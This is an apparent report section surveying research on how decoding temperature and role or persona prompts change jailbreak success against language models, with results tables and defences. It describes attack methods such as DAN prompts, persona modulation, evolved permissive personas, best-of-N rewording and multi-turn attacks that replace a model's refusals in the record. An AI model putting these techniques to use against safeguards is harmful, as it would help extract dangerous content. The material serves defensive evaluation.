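The clearest benefit of a low temperature under attack appears in an appendix by Park and colleagues. They tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with an attack called LAA, which uses the model's token probabilities to guide its search for text to add to a request. With no role prompt, the attack succeeded on 1 of 50 requests (2%) at temperature 0 and 10 of 50 (20%) at temperature 1. The Wilson interval for the higher rate, about 11% to 33%, lies just above the interval for the lower rate, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

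Park and colleagues think that LAA depends partly on random sampling, and they point out that its original results were reported at temperature 1. AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten jailbreaks through many small changes, was originally tested at 0.7, and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, was tested at 0. Published success rates for the three attacks are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same model.

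Role prompts made the effect of temperature harder to predict. Under LAA, the success rate at temperature 0 ranged from 2% to 58% depending on the role, and the differences narrowed as the temperature rose. AutoDAN's success rate was 16% or 18% for every role at temperature 0, but the roles differed more at higher temperatures. PAIR's rates stayed between 0% and 18%, with no clear trend.

Sharpening would produce the LAA pattern if adding a role made compliance, rather than refusal, the most probable answer to many requests. Even if the probabilities changed only slightly, greedy decoding would switch from refusing to complying, whereas sampling at temperature 1 would show only a modest rise in compliance. For AutoDAN, Park and colleagues suggest that the attack text determines the answer so strongly under greedy decoding that the role has little influence. They did not test either explanation.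 The tenfold reduction seen without a role may not carry over to an agent that has one, so the developer of the shop's agent would have to test its role and temperature together.

A much larger test appeared in the 2024 paper that introduced best-of-N, an attack that sends a model many copies of a request with random changes to the text, such as altered spelling or capital letters, until one works. The test used up to 10,000 copies of each of 159 harmful requests, first at temperature 1 and then at temperature 0. The attack succeeded less often at temperature 0 on every text model, but the reduction ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus to 27.7 for a Gemini Pro model.

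The random changes to the text largely made up for the randomness that greedy decoding had removed. Repeating the original requests 500 times at temperature 0 gained the researchers almost nothing. This matches the prediction that a low temperature stops an attacker who only repeats a request but not one who rewords it. The models are now old, and the comparison used a very large number of tries. An attacker limited to ten tries might have lost proportionally more at temperature 0.

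The same researchers took prompts that had worked once and sent each one another hundred times. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, these prompts produced a harmful answer 46.0% of the time at temperature 1 and 51.7% at temperature 0. At temperature 0, the prompts split into two groups: some worked almost every time and others almost never. Once an attacker had found a prompt in the first group, the low temperature made it more reliable.

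Low temperatures help least against the strongest attacks. In *Strong but Brittle*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) tested open models that reason about safety before they answer, using attacks whose success rates reached 90% or more. Changing the temperature from 0 to 1.6 had "only marginal effects". Wei and colleagues had also found earlier that their best attacks on GPT-4 worked at both 0 and 1. If compliance is already the most probable response to most requests, greedy decoding can prevent only the few successes that depend on chance sampling.

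Together with the LAA result, this fits the two-outcome formula fairly well. Setting the temperature to 0 prevented most of the successes of an attack that seldom worked, but made little difference to attacks that usually worked. The evidence is limited because the LAA result comes from one small model released in 2023. To rely on this defence, a developer would also need to know in advance that attackers will use only weak methods, and the developer of a public website can't know that.

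### Whose temperature it is

In an experiment with an automated attack, the target, the model that writes the attacks and the judge can each have a different temperature. The shop's developer controls only the target's. For PAIR, Park and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the attacks and ran the target at temperature 0. A higher temperature for the attacking model would make its rewordings more varied.

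At temperature 0, the target model's answer to a given prompt is nearly repeatable, but a second run of the attack could produce different prompts and so a different success rate. To measure how much the rate varies, a researcher has to repeat the whole attack, including the step that writes the prompts.

If a model's weights are public, an attacker can run a copy, try many settings and keep whichever answer is most useful. Howard and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues which found that changing settings such as temperature was enough to raise the rate of harmful answers from open models substantially. The finding therefore points to a risk of releasing weights and doesn't show that any one temperature is dangerous. A developer who runs the model on a private server and fixes the temperature there prevents visitors from using this method on the product, though they can still use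 it on their own copies.

Some developers can't control the temperature either, because the setting has no effect on their model. OpenRouter reports that this is the case for Claude Sonnet 5. A developer who is unsure about a model can send it the same requests many times at the lowest and highest settings and compare how much the answers vary. Testing only the lowest setting would not be enough, because answers can vary at temperature 0 even when the setting works, as Qwen 2.5's wording did on more than 80% of requests in Larsen's experiment.

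## Experiments with ordinary roles and personalities

An ordinary role prompt can make the same jailbreak succeed much more or much less often, and it is hard to predict which from the prompt's wording. The clearest evidence is the main experiment by Park and colleagues, who tested temperature only as a side question.

### One attack under six conditions

Park and colleagues used seven open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: two sizes of Llama 2, and one model each from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Vicuna series. They ran each model with no role prompt and then with five personality prompts. Each prompt described a person who scores high on one of psychology's Big Five personality traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and distress).

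The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used test set.
2. They ran three attacks (PAIR, LAA and AutoDAN) on each model with no role prompt. This gave them a finished attack prompt for every request.
3. They sent each finished prompt, unchanged, to the model under all six conditions at temperature 0.
4. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 10 for how fully it carried out the harmful request. Only a 10 counted as a success.

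Any difference between conditions therefore comes from the system prompt, apart from the slight variation that can remain at temperature 0.

Without an attack, no harmful request succeeded under any condition. With one, the success rate often depended on the personality, as these selected results show:

| Model and attack | No role | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
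| Llama 2 7B, LAA | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
| Llama 2 7B, PAIR | 4% | 2% | 2% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B, AutoDAN | 16% | 16% | 16% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Llama 2 13B, LAA | 14% | 38% | 14% | 18% | 6% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LAA | 90% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 52% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AutoDAN | 54% | 58% | 42% | 36% | 2% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B, AutoDAN | 8% | 10% | 8% | 20% | 18% | 18% |

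The conscientious prompt raised LAA's success on the smaller Llama 2 model from 1 request in 50 to 29. It made no difference under AutoDAN, and under PAIR the rate fell from 4% to 2%. (In their discussion, Park and colleagues describe the PAIR result as a four-point rise, which contradicts their full results.)

A developer could easily have picked this prompt as a safe choice. It describes someone organised, dutiful and self-disciplined, who is cautious and takes time to consider the consequences of their actions. The last part resembles a harm-first instruction. Perhaps the model responded more to the dutifulness than to the caution, since a dutiful person finishes the task they are given, but the experiment did not vary the two separately.

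The agreeable prompt had the opposite effect on Llama 3.1, cutting AutoDAN's success from 54% to 2%. But it more than doubled the same attack's success on Mistral, and it raised LAA's success on the smaller Llama 2 model from 2% to 10%. Park and colleagues conclude that no trait is safe or unsafe in itself, because a trait's effect depends on the model and the attack.

In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality gave a higher success rate than no role. This figure overstates how regular the harm was, because each combination had five chances to exceed the baseline. In nine of the 18, the largest rise was 4 percentage points or less, which is at most two requests. Across all 105 comparisons, a personality raised the rate in 52, lowered it in 33 and left it unchanged in 20. Only four combinations, all with Llama models, had changes of more than 20 points.

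No personality gave Qwen, Mistral or Vicuna much protection against LAA. The attack succeeded on more than 90% of requests when these models had no role, and on at least 90% under every personality.

Two models that look equally robust without a role can also differ once they have one. With no role, LAA succeeded 88% of the time on Llama 3 and 90% on Llama 3.1. With the personalities, it succeeded between 72% and 84% of the time on Llama 3, and between 38% and 86% on Llama 3.1. Park and colleagues suggest reporting this spread as a score equal to 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the success rates, so that 1 means the role makes no difference. A high score does not mean that a model is safe. Vicuna had the highest score under LAA, 0.977, because the attack nearly always worked on it.

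### Fifteen everyday roles

Park and colleagues also tested roles that people actually use, since few developers would tell a support agent that it is neurotic. From a public collection of prompts shared by users, they kept those that began with "Act as" and were about as long as the personality prompts. They removed any that contained harmful material or depended on a user's documents, and drew 15 at random from the remaining 51, so they did not pick the roles for their results. They tested these roles only with LAA and only on the two Llama 2 models.

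| Role prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 14% |
| Creative writing coach | 86% | 48% |
| Data analyst | 74% | 12% |
| Frontend developer | 68% | 6% |
| English tutor | 52% | 18% |
| Résumé editor | 40% | 20% |
| Philosophy tutor | 24% | 64% |
| Backend engineer | 22% | 14% |
| Performance engineer | 20% | 4% |
| Executive assistant | 10% | 38% |

All 15 roles raised the attack's success rate on the smaller model, to an average of 52%. On the larger model, 11 roles raised it, three lowered it and one left it unchanged, for an average of 25%. The performance engineer role, whose job is to speed up code, raised the rate from 2% to 20% on the smaller model and lowered it from 14% to 4% on the larger one.

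Across all 15 roles, the rank correlation between the two sizes of Llama 2 is close to zero, so a role's rank on one is almost useless for predicting its rank on the other. On the larger model, the three roles that lowered the rate were all technical, and the philosophy tutor, which encourages open-ended ethical discussion, had the highest rate. On the smaller model, the philosophy tutor was among the best roles, and the data analyst and frontend developer were among the worst. A developer who looked only at the larger model might wrongly decide that technical roles are safe and conversational ones are risky. If the developer of the shop's agent tested a role on one model and then switched to a larger one, the first test would be of little use.

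### Meaning, wording and the presence of any prompt

Part of the effect comes from what the role means. Park and colleagues had GPT-4o replace words in each personality prompt with synonyms, keeping the sentence order and roughly the same length. They kept ten versions of each prompt that scored close in meaning to the original on an automatic measure, then ran LAA on the larger Llama 2 model. With no role, the attack succeeded 14% of the time.

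| Personality | Original prompt | Average of ten rewordings | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 38% | 46.8% | 40–56% |
| Neurotic | 22% | 36.8% | 24–46% |
| Extraverted | 18% | 34.8% | 26–48% |
| Conscientious | 14% | 20.0% | 12–30% |
| Agreeable | 6% | 18.4% | 8–32% |

On average across the rewordings, the five personalities ranked in the same order as they did with the original prompts. Differences between personalities accounted for about 74% of the variation among the 50 rewordings, far more than chance would produce. These differences also corresponded to differences in the model's internal activations.

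But the wording mattered too, especially for the agreeable personality, the only one that had seemed protective. The original agreeable prompt cut the success rate from 14% to 6%. Only one of its ten rewordings lowered the rate, and seven raised it. Four of the five original prompts gave a lower rate than any of their rewordings, and the experiment doesn't show why. A developer who reworded a protective role could lose the benefit without noticing.

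Some of the effect may come from having any system prompt. Under LAA, all five personalities and all 15 everyday roles made the smaller Llama 2 model less safe, which suggests that almost any added text might have done the same. The experiment compared each role only with no role, and a neutral prompt of similar length would have tested this. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) has the same limitation. In its psychology task about dividing rewards between groups, each of two personas sharply reduced refusals compared with no persona. The paper notes that a persona with no traits, such as a bare name, would be needed to separate the effect of having any role from the effect of these two.

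Park and colleagues tested whether an attacker gains from knowing the personality prompt. They repeated the LAA attack with the prompt already in place during the search, so that the attack could adapt to it. This gave no general advantage. On the smaller Llama 2 model, the attack's success rate under the conscientious prompt was 54%, compared with 56% when the search had run without it. An attacker therefore didn't need to know the role to benefit from it. The test is weaker evidence about a determined attacker, who could rewrite the whole request around the role. The search hardly adapted to it, and about 80% of the searches ended with the same attack text as before.

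### How far the result holds

The judge's errors are too small to explain the largest differences. Three experts labelled 100 answers, agreeing 93% of the time, and GPT-4 matched their majority verdict on 92. It marked 4.8% of the unsuccessful attacks as successes and missed 13.2% of the successful ones. A list of refusal phrases did much worse, matching the experts on only 62 answers and marking 53.2% of the unsuccessful attacks as successes. However, Park and colleagues report error rates only for the whole sample, and a role could change them by changing the style of the answers. For example, an extraverted character might refuse cheerfully without using any of the listed phrases.

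The rise on the smaller Llama 2 model also persisted with more requests. On all 520 AdvBench requests, LAA succeeded on 1.5% with no role, 48.3% with the neurotic prompt and 53.9% with the conscientious one. Some kinds of harm were harder to elicit than others in this larger set. Of 162 requests for malicious software, only 12% failed under every condition, compared with 67% of the 12 about terrorist content and 60% of the 10 about endangering children. The last two groups are small, but the difference suggests that training made some refusals more robust to a change of role than others.

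On two other test sets, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench, the attack never succeeded against the same model, with or without a personality. The researchers scored these answers with the list of refusal phrases, but this scoring method can't easily explain the difference. It tends to count too many successes, and on AdvBench it gave a rise from 2% to 56%, almost the same as with GPT-4's scoring. The study's most striking result therefore depends on one attack, one small model from 2023 and one set of requests.

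Personalities did help consistently against LAA on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. All five lowered the attack's success rate on both models and all three test sets, and some of the reductions were large. On JailbreakBench, three of the five brought Llama 3's rate from 58% to about 30%. A role prompt clearly can reduce an attack's success, but none of these would have made the models safe, since the lowest rate was still 30%.

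### Newer and larger models

In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 25 personality prompts on four models, two of which have 27 billion parameters. They sent about 380 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, on eight subjects, including medicine, violence and computer security. They compared the personality prompts with a neutral system prompt that described a helpful, balanced assistant, and did not test the models without a system prompt. They used Llama Guard 3, a classifier built to detect unsafe text, to evaluate the answers.

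| Unsafe answers, by personality prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral assistant | 3.3% | 10.7% | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| Agreeable | 2.7% | 7.0% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Conscientious | 5.4% | 19.3% | 7.7% | 8.3% |
| Conscientious and agreeable | 3.7% | 12.3% | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| Conscientious, agreeable and calm | 14.7% | 47.8% | 37.2% | 43.5% |
| Neurotic | 31.3% | 23.0% | 31.8% | 33.8% |
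| Careless (low conscientiousness) | 41.4% | 42.0% | 35.2% | 47.0% |

Only 2 of the 96 combinations of personality and model produced fewer unsafe answers than the neutral prompt. Both used the agreeable personality, and the improvements were less than 4 points. Some of the increases are unsurprising, since the personalities included psychopathy and narcissism. But the "calm authority" personality also made unsafe answers at least four times as common as the neutral prompt did on every model, even though its traits of high conscientiousness, high agreeableness and low neuroticism sound like those of a good adviser. Neither low neuroticism alone nor the other two traits without it had nearly as large an effect.

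These results conflict with those of Park and colleagues in two ways. First, open requests never succeeded in their experiment, but in the newer study the rate of unsafe answers to such requests reached 31.3% for Llama 3.1, a model both studies tested, when it had a neurotic personality. The judges probably account for part of the gap, because a classifier that flags any unsafe content will count more answers than a judge that requires a perfect score of 10. The requests also differed.

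The other conflict is about whether a role's effect carries over from one model to another. Li and colleagues found that it largely does, with rank correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.71 to 0.96. Much of this agreement probably comes from the extreme personalities on their list, such as careless or psychopathic characters, which raised the rate on every model. A developer choosing between an English tutor and an executive assistant is comparing much milder roles, for which the Llama 2 results showed no agreement. Jailbreaks may also interact with a role in ways that plain requests do not.

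Li and colleagues gave ten of the prompts, including the neutral one, to two 32-billion-parameter models that reason in writing before they answer, and 21.5% and 23.3% of the answers were still unsafe. Adding five harmless sample dialogues in the character's voice helped some models a great deal. The average rate of unsafe answers fell from 31.6% to 2.8% on Gemma, but only from 28.9% to 23.0% on the larger Qwen. The samples may help for reasons unrelated to the role, since neutral samples with no personality also gave a low rate on Llama.

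A role's status may matter too. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports that agents complied with another agent's unsafe requests more often when they had the lower-status role. The shop's support assistant is in a similar position, because its role is to serve the customer. Some of the requests were mild, such as asking for a dirty joke, so the result may not apply to seriously harmful requests.

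### A role that is about safety

The strongest evidence for role prompts comes from a role whose job is to prevent harm. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested 12 roles, including a "Safety Monitor". The Safety Monitor prompt raised the share of attacks refused on JailbreakBench from 53.2% to 70.9%, and it also raised refusals on two other test sets. A short version of the prompt added only 8.9 points on JailbreakBench, about half as much.

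Hu and colleagues' evidence is not strong enough to support their conclusion that persona prompting is the most effective way to manage the risk of jailbreaks. This experiment compared the role only with no role, and 29.1% of the attacks were still not refused. The gain also came from a prompt about safety, so it does not suggest that a model told to act as an English tutor or data analyst would refuse more.

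The role produced larger gains on models whose training had put more emphasis on following system prompts. Two models that a developer had trained further on reasoning examples, but no safety examples, refused none of the attacks, whatever the role. The role could strengthen a model's existing tendency to refuse, but it could not make up for one that later training had removed.

Role prompts also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 71.6% with no role to 68.0% with short expert roles and 66.3% with long ones. Longer prompts brought more refusals but also more wrong answers. The shop's developer would have to check that a detailed role did not make the agent worse at answering questions about repairs.

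### Voice without values

A model can speak entirely in character while its decisions about harmful requests stay the same. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Personascope*. The adoption depth score records whether the model claims to be the character and still does when asked to step out of the role. The value drift score records how far the model's behaviour moves towards harm, mostly through tests of refusal and moral judgement. A language model scored the answers to 30 test items.

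Most of the combinations the researchers tried had high depth and low drift. Spiral, a character that other people had found in GPT-4o, was a clear example. The model adopted its voice almost completely, with a depth score of at least 0.81 out of 1, and still refused all 40 harmful requests. An AI character called Thor also refused all 40, even though the researchers brought it back with a system prompt that waived ethical constraints. But its depth score was only 0.51. The model gave its name as Thor in all eight trials, then slipped back into an ordinary assistant's manner under closer questioning.

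A model could also adopt the same character with different values, depending on how it was given the character. After GPT-4.1 was shown sample answers written as Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, it called itself Voldemort but refused to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. When a system prompt assigned it the same character, it gave advice in Voldemort's voice. Asking the model who it was would not have revealed this difference.

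Models also differ in how readily they take on a role. With the Voldemort system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35 for depth and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96. Claude rarely refused the questions about its identity, but it often answered them as its usual self. Berczi and colleagues think the likely reason is Anthropic's character and safety training. If so, the training that stops a model from becoming a villain may also limit how much a developer can change it with a more careful role.

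The study can't test that directly, because value drift measures only movement towards harm. A benign character, Curie, had almost no drift. This shows that the role did not make the model worse, but it can't show whether the role made the model safer. The scores are also rough, because most came from eight samples per question and some depended heavily on phrasing. One measure of how a fine-tuned character described itself fell from 0.80 to 0 when the researchers replaced a leading question with an open one.

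### Keeping a role over time

Advocates of strict role prompts often argue that they keep a model's behaviour stable. In the test by de Souza Melo, the strict analyst prompt kept the model in its role every time, while the loose one sometimes let it drift, though never out of its role completely. The strict prompt added rules, prohibitions and guidance on how to respond, so the result can't show which of these made the difference. The test also presented each challenge with no earlier conversation, which is easier than what a real agent faces.

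Roles fade in long conversations. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) had seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, play eight fictional characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds. At ten points in each conversation, it tested the model with harmful requests and with harmless ones that sounded similar. The models kept to their characters less and less, especially when users asked for practical help such as recipes or travel plans, as they mostly do with a support agent.

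At the start of a conversation, models with a role answered more harmful requests than models with no role and refused more harmless ones. As the conversation went on, they refused more of the harmful requests, approaching the rate of models with no role. Their refusals of harmless requests did not improve in the same way, and increased in conversations about the character's own life and opinions.

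These models became safer as their roles faded because the roles had made them less safe to begin with. A role that initially reduced harmful answers might lose that benefit in the same way, although Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested only fictional characters, not professional roles. A developer relying on such a role would need to test attacks late in a long conversation as well as in the first message.

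## Experiments in which the attacker supplies the role

A model that will act as an English tutor for a developer may also act as a criminal for an attacker. Both requests use the model's ability to write as whatever character the prompt describes. Companies can't simply train this ability away, because developers and ordinary users want it. A role-play attack exploits this ability by making staying in character conflict with refusing, which is a case of competing objectives.

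The authority of an attacker's role depends on how the attacker reaches the model. A visitor to the shop's website can write only user messages, so any role they suggest competes with the developer's. Someone who pays for direct access to the same model can also write the system prompt. Two of the studies described below, one on persona modulation and one on an automated search for personas, let the attacker write the system prompt for most or all of the models they tested, so their results don't apply directly to the shop's agent.

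### "Do Anything Now" and persona modulation

Soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, users began sharing "Do Anything Now" prompts, which told the model to play a chatbot with no restrictions. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts of this and other kinds posted over the following year. The five most effective succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some of the test questions covered topics such as political lobbying and legal advice, which OpenAI's rules restricted but which are much less dangerous than weapons.

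With a new version of ChatGPT in November 2023, the success rate fell below 10% for about 71% of the prompts. But changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%, so the new safeguard apparently detected familiar wording better than the tactic itself.

Persona modulation uses a different character for each kind of harm. For example, an attacker who wants disinformation asks the model to be a propagandist. Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, had GPT-4 invent the characters and write the prompts. They tested 43 kinds of harm and collected 45 answers for each from every model.

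| Harmful answers | No persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna 33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

The true rates were probably higher, because the automated judge missed about a third of the harmful answers in a sample that the researchers checked by hand. Some of the questions, such as one about the roles of men and women in society, were harmless as worded, and a model could answer them harmlessly when it wasn't playing a sexist character. The low rates without a persona therefore don't show that the models were refusing. With a persona, xenophobia had the highest rate, at 96%, and disinformation and sexism were both above 80%. In these categories, expressing the character's opinions is itself the harm. Shah and colleagues also obtained instructions for making drugs and bombs, but in those cases a person edited the prompts and continued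 the conversation.

These rates no longer describe current models. In *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (2023), later extended to models in use up to 2025, Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues report that they could not reproduce persona modulation because the model flagged the prompts as policy violations. Asking the model to play a notorious real person didn't work either. But introducing a detailed fictional character over several messages still obtained dangerous information for all 40 test questions on GPT-4.1 mini and 39 of 40 on GPT-4o mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each answered both questions they were asked, but two questions are too few to estimate a rate.

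This later attack didn't use the system prompt, so a visitor to the shop's website could try it. The experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work against a model whose developer had already given it a role.

### A search for permissive personas

In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) automated the search for a character that makes a model stop refusing. They started with 35 descriptions of characters from novels and films, with the names removed. Over 40 rounds, a language model blended and reworded the descriptions, and the software kept the ones that led to the fewest refusals. The resulting personas did not mention any particular harmful request, so an attacker could combine them with other jailbreaks, such as PAP, which rewrites a request to make it more persuasive.

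The results on the 520 AdvBench requests show why researchers have to measure refusals and harm separately:

| Attack | GPT-4o refused | GPT-4o harmful | GPT-4o mini refused | GPT-4o mini harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 3.7% | 98.7% | 4.8% |
| Persona | 0.8% | 4.4% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| PAP | 57.7% | 54.6% | 59.8% | 48.1% |
| Persona and PAP | 0.8% | 71.2% | 0.8% | 68.1% |

With the persona alone, GPT-4o almost stopped refusing, but it gave only about four more harmful answers than before. Most of its answers avoided the request without openly declining it. (Refused and harmful answers can add up to more than 100% because separate judges counted them, and some answers began with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content.)

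The persona had a larger effect when combined with PAP, raising harmful answers by 17 points on GPT-4o and 20 on GPT-4o mini. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the persona weakens the model's tendency to refuse and leaves it open to other attacks. But it didn't strengthen every attack. On their second test set, TrustLLM, adding the persona to the GPTFuzzer attack slightly reduced GPT-4o's harmful answers, from 43.1% to 40.7%.

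In another run on GPT-4o mini, the researchers selected personas for eliciting harmful answers rather than for reducing refusals. The best of these personas, used alone, elicited harmful answers to 45.1% of the TrustLLM requests, compared with 28.8% for the original persona. Unlike the original, it did not make PAP more effective.

The persona found on GPT-4o mini also worked on some other models. It cut refusals on AdvBench from 99.6% to 24.6% on Qwen 2.5 14B, but only to 87.5% on Llama 3.1 8B. Even so, adding it to PAP raised Llama's harmful answers from 49.3% to 80.5%. A developer who tested the persona alone on Llama would have greatly underestimated the risk.

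### Telling the model to resist

Zhang and colleagues tried three defences against the personas. The first added a sentence to the system prompt telling the model that it was a helpful assistant, knew right from wrong and would not easily adopt a bad persona. The second had GPT-4o reword the attacker's persona, and the third used an existing prompt that puts safety first.

| Requests refused | GPT-4o, AdvBench | GPT-4o, TrustLLM | GPT-4o mini, AdvBench | GPT-4o mini, TrustLLM |
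|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 99.2% | 90.9% | 98.7% | 84.8% |
| Persona, no defence | 0.8% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| Told to resist bad personas | 48.5% | 18.8% | 5.0% | 6.9% |
| Persona reworded | 26.7% | 23.3% | 30.2% | 22.4% |
| Told to put safety first | 16.2% | 11.2% | 18.5% | 26.6% |

The instruction to resist bad personas brought GPT-4o's refusals on AdvBench back up to 48.5%, but it brought GPT-4o mini's up to only 5.0%. No defence was best in every column, and none restored even half of the original refusals. Rewording gave the most consistent results, but it requires the developer to know which part of the prompt is the attacker's persona.

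The table reports only refusals, so it can't show how much harm the defences prevented. Most of the restored refusals must have replaced harmless answers, because GPT-4o gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of the AdvBench requests when the persona was used without a defence. Testing the defences against the persona and PAP together would have been more informative.

These defences might work better for the shop's agent, because in the experiments the attacker's persona was in the system prompt alongside the protective instruction. The researchers also tried their 35 starting personas in different positions. The most effective one reduced GPT-4o mini's refusals on AdvBench to 47.5% when placed in the system prompt, but only to 84.8% when placed at the end of the user's message. On the other hand, the researchers did not evolve new personas against the defences, as a determined attacker would.

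Developers can't assume that a jailbroken model will give poor answers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and found that more capable models lost less of their ability when jailbroken. Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking effort, did almost as well on biology questions under nearly all the attacks as without them, although some loss tended to remain on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning.

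### Roles built up in conversation

An attacker can also establish a role gradually. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, compared single-message attacks with attacks that last several turns. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the single-message attack PAIR succeeded on 3% of requests, while ActorAttack, which builds a conversation around personas, succeeded on 66.5%. The number of turns can't explain the whole difference, because another single-message attack, which disguised requests as code, succeeded on 39.5%.

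Their own method keeps the model in a professional role and replaces its refusals in the conversation record with neutral text, because a model that has refused once is more likely to refuse again. The mixture model of Wolf and colleagues predicts this effect. Storing the record on the shop's own server is a useful defence against this technique, because visitors to the shop's website couldn't then edit it.

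In some attacks, the attacker claims a role, such as doctor or student. In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) added such identities to tree-of-attacks, an automated search that keeps rewriting the most promising prompts. With Llama 3.3 70B writing the attacks, this raised the success rate against GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 57.7% to 97.3%.

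The claimed identities probably account for little of that rise. The new method also gave the attacking model descriptions of jailbreak tactics, and adding these alone raised the success rate by 34.7 points, leaving about 5 points for the identities. It also ran six searches in parallel and sent about 60% more queries per request. The identities mainly increased the number of successful prompts for each request. So if the shop blocked one false story, such as a customer claiming to be a security researcher, attackers would still have many others to use.

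### Characters who are meant to be malicious

A game developer may deliberately give a model a malicious character, and staying in character can then conflict with safety. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, tested open and proprietary models and traced the conflict to the combination of a villain and a risky question. There is little danger when a villain discusses the weather, or when the risky question goes to a hero whose principles give him a reason to refuse.

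The conflict also makes models worse at playing villains. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that leading models play villains less faithfully than good characters, and struggle most with deceit, manipulation and selfishness. The paper attributes this to safety training. A model could avoid part of the problem by refusing in the villain's voice, since it can adopt a character's manner without his values. GPT-4.1 did this when it learned Voldemort's voice from sample answers.

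Liao, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Stay in Character, Stay Safe*, developed a way to produce such refusals without retraining, called Dual-Cycle Adversarial Self-Evolution. It has four steps:

1. One language model writes attacks that exploit the character's personality and history.
2. The model playing the character answers them, and a judge checks whether each answer is both safe and in character.
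3. The software turns failures into written rules and corrected examples. Some rules apply to every character, while others explain how a particular character would refuse. The attacking model learns from its failures too.
4. When a user sends a new request, the software adds the most relevant rules and examples to the prompt.

In one example, a user asks for an undetectable poison. Playing D'Artagnan, the musketeer, the model refuses because poison is a coward's weapon. Playing the horror-film killer Freddy Krueger, it mocks the request as boring and tells the user to use claws instead. Liao and colleagues count the Freddy answer as safe because it contains no recipe, although it still encourages violence. The model had already refused in its ordinary voice without the method, so in this case the method improved its role-play more than its safety.

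Across ten roles, the method improved both fidelity and resistance to attack:

| Model | Role-playing score, before | After | Jailbreaks refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 24.6 | 35.4 | 62.5% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.4 | 35.6 | 79.6% | 84.0% |

The gains in role-playing and refusal had largely different causes. On Kimi K2, removing the attacking model left the role-playing score almost as high, at 35.0, but lowered the refusal rate to 66.1%. Better role-playing therefore did little for safety without rules learned from attacks.

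The attacks improved as well. Against the strongest version of the attacking model, the method raised refusals from 62 to 76 of 100 malicious requests. When attacker and defender had trained for the same number of rounds, the refusal rate stayed between 73% and 76% from round 250 to round 1,000, so the defence improved about as fast as the attacks.

These results provide less evidence about malicious characters than the examples suggest. The ten roles included Stephen Hawking and Queen Catherine, and the jailbreak scores come from attacks that hide requests in ciphers or code. Liao and colleagues list a persona-based attack, AIM, in their set-up but leave it out of their main results. *Disentangling Intent from Role* uses training to seek the same separation of character and safety.

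Staying faithful to an ordinary role, such as the shop's repair adviser, seldom conflicts with safety, except when a harmful request looks like part of the job.

### Current commercial models

Fixed role-play prompts now rarely work on some of the leading models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Claude models with roughly 50,000 attempts each. Static attacks, including role-play, ciphers and other disguises, had confirmed success rates of 0.2% or less. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed, a much stricter standard than the single judge used in most of the older experiments.

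Adaptive attacks succeeded more often. Tree-of-attacks, the search that Morasso and colleagues extended with personas, succeeded on 5.0% of harmful requests against Claude Fable 5, 8.5% against Opus 4.8 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. The remaining danger from role-play therefore probably comes from roles that an attacker keeps revising, though these figures don't separate the effect of roles from that of other tactics.

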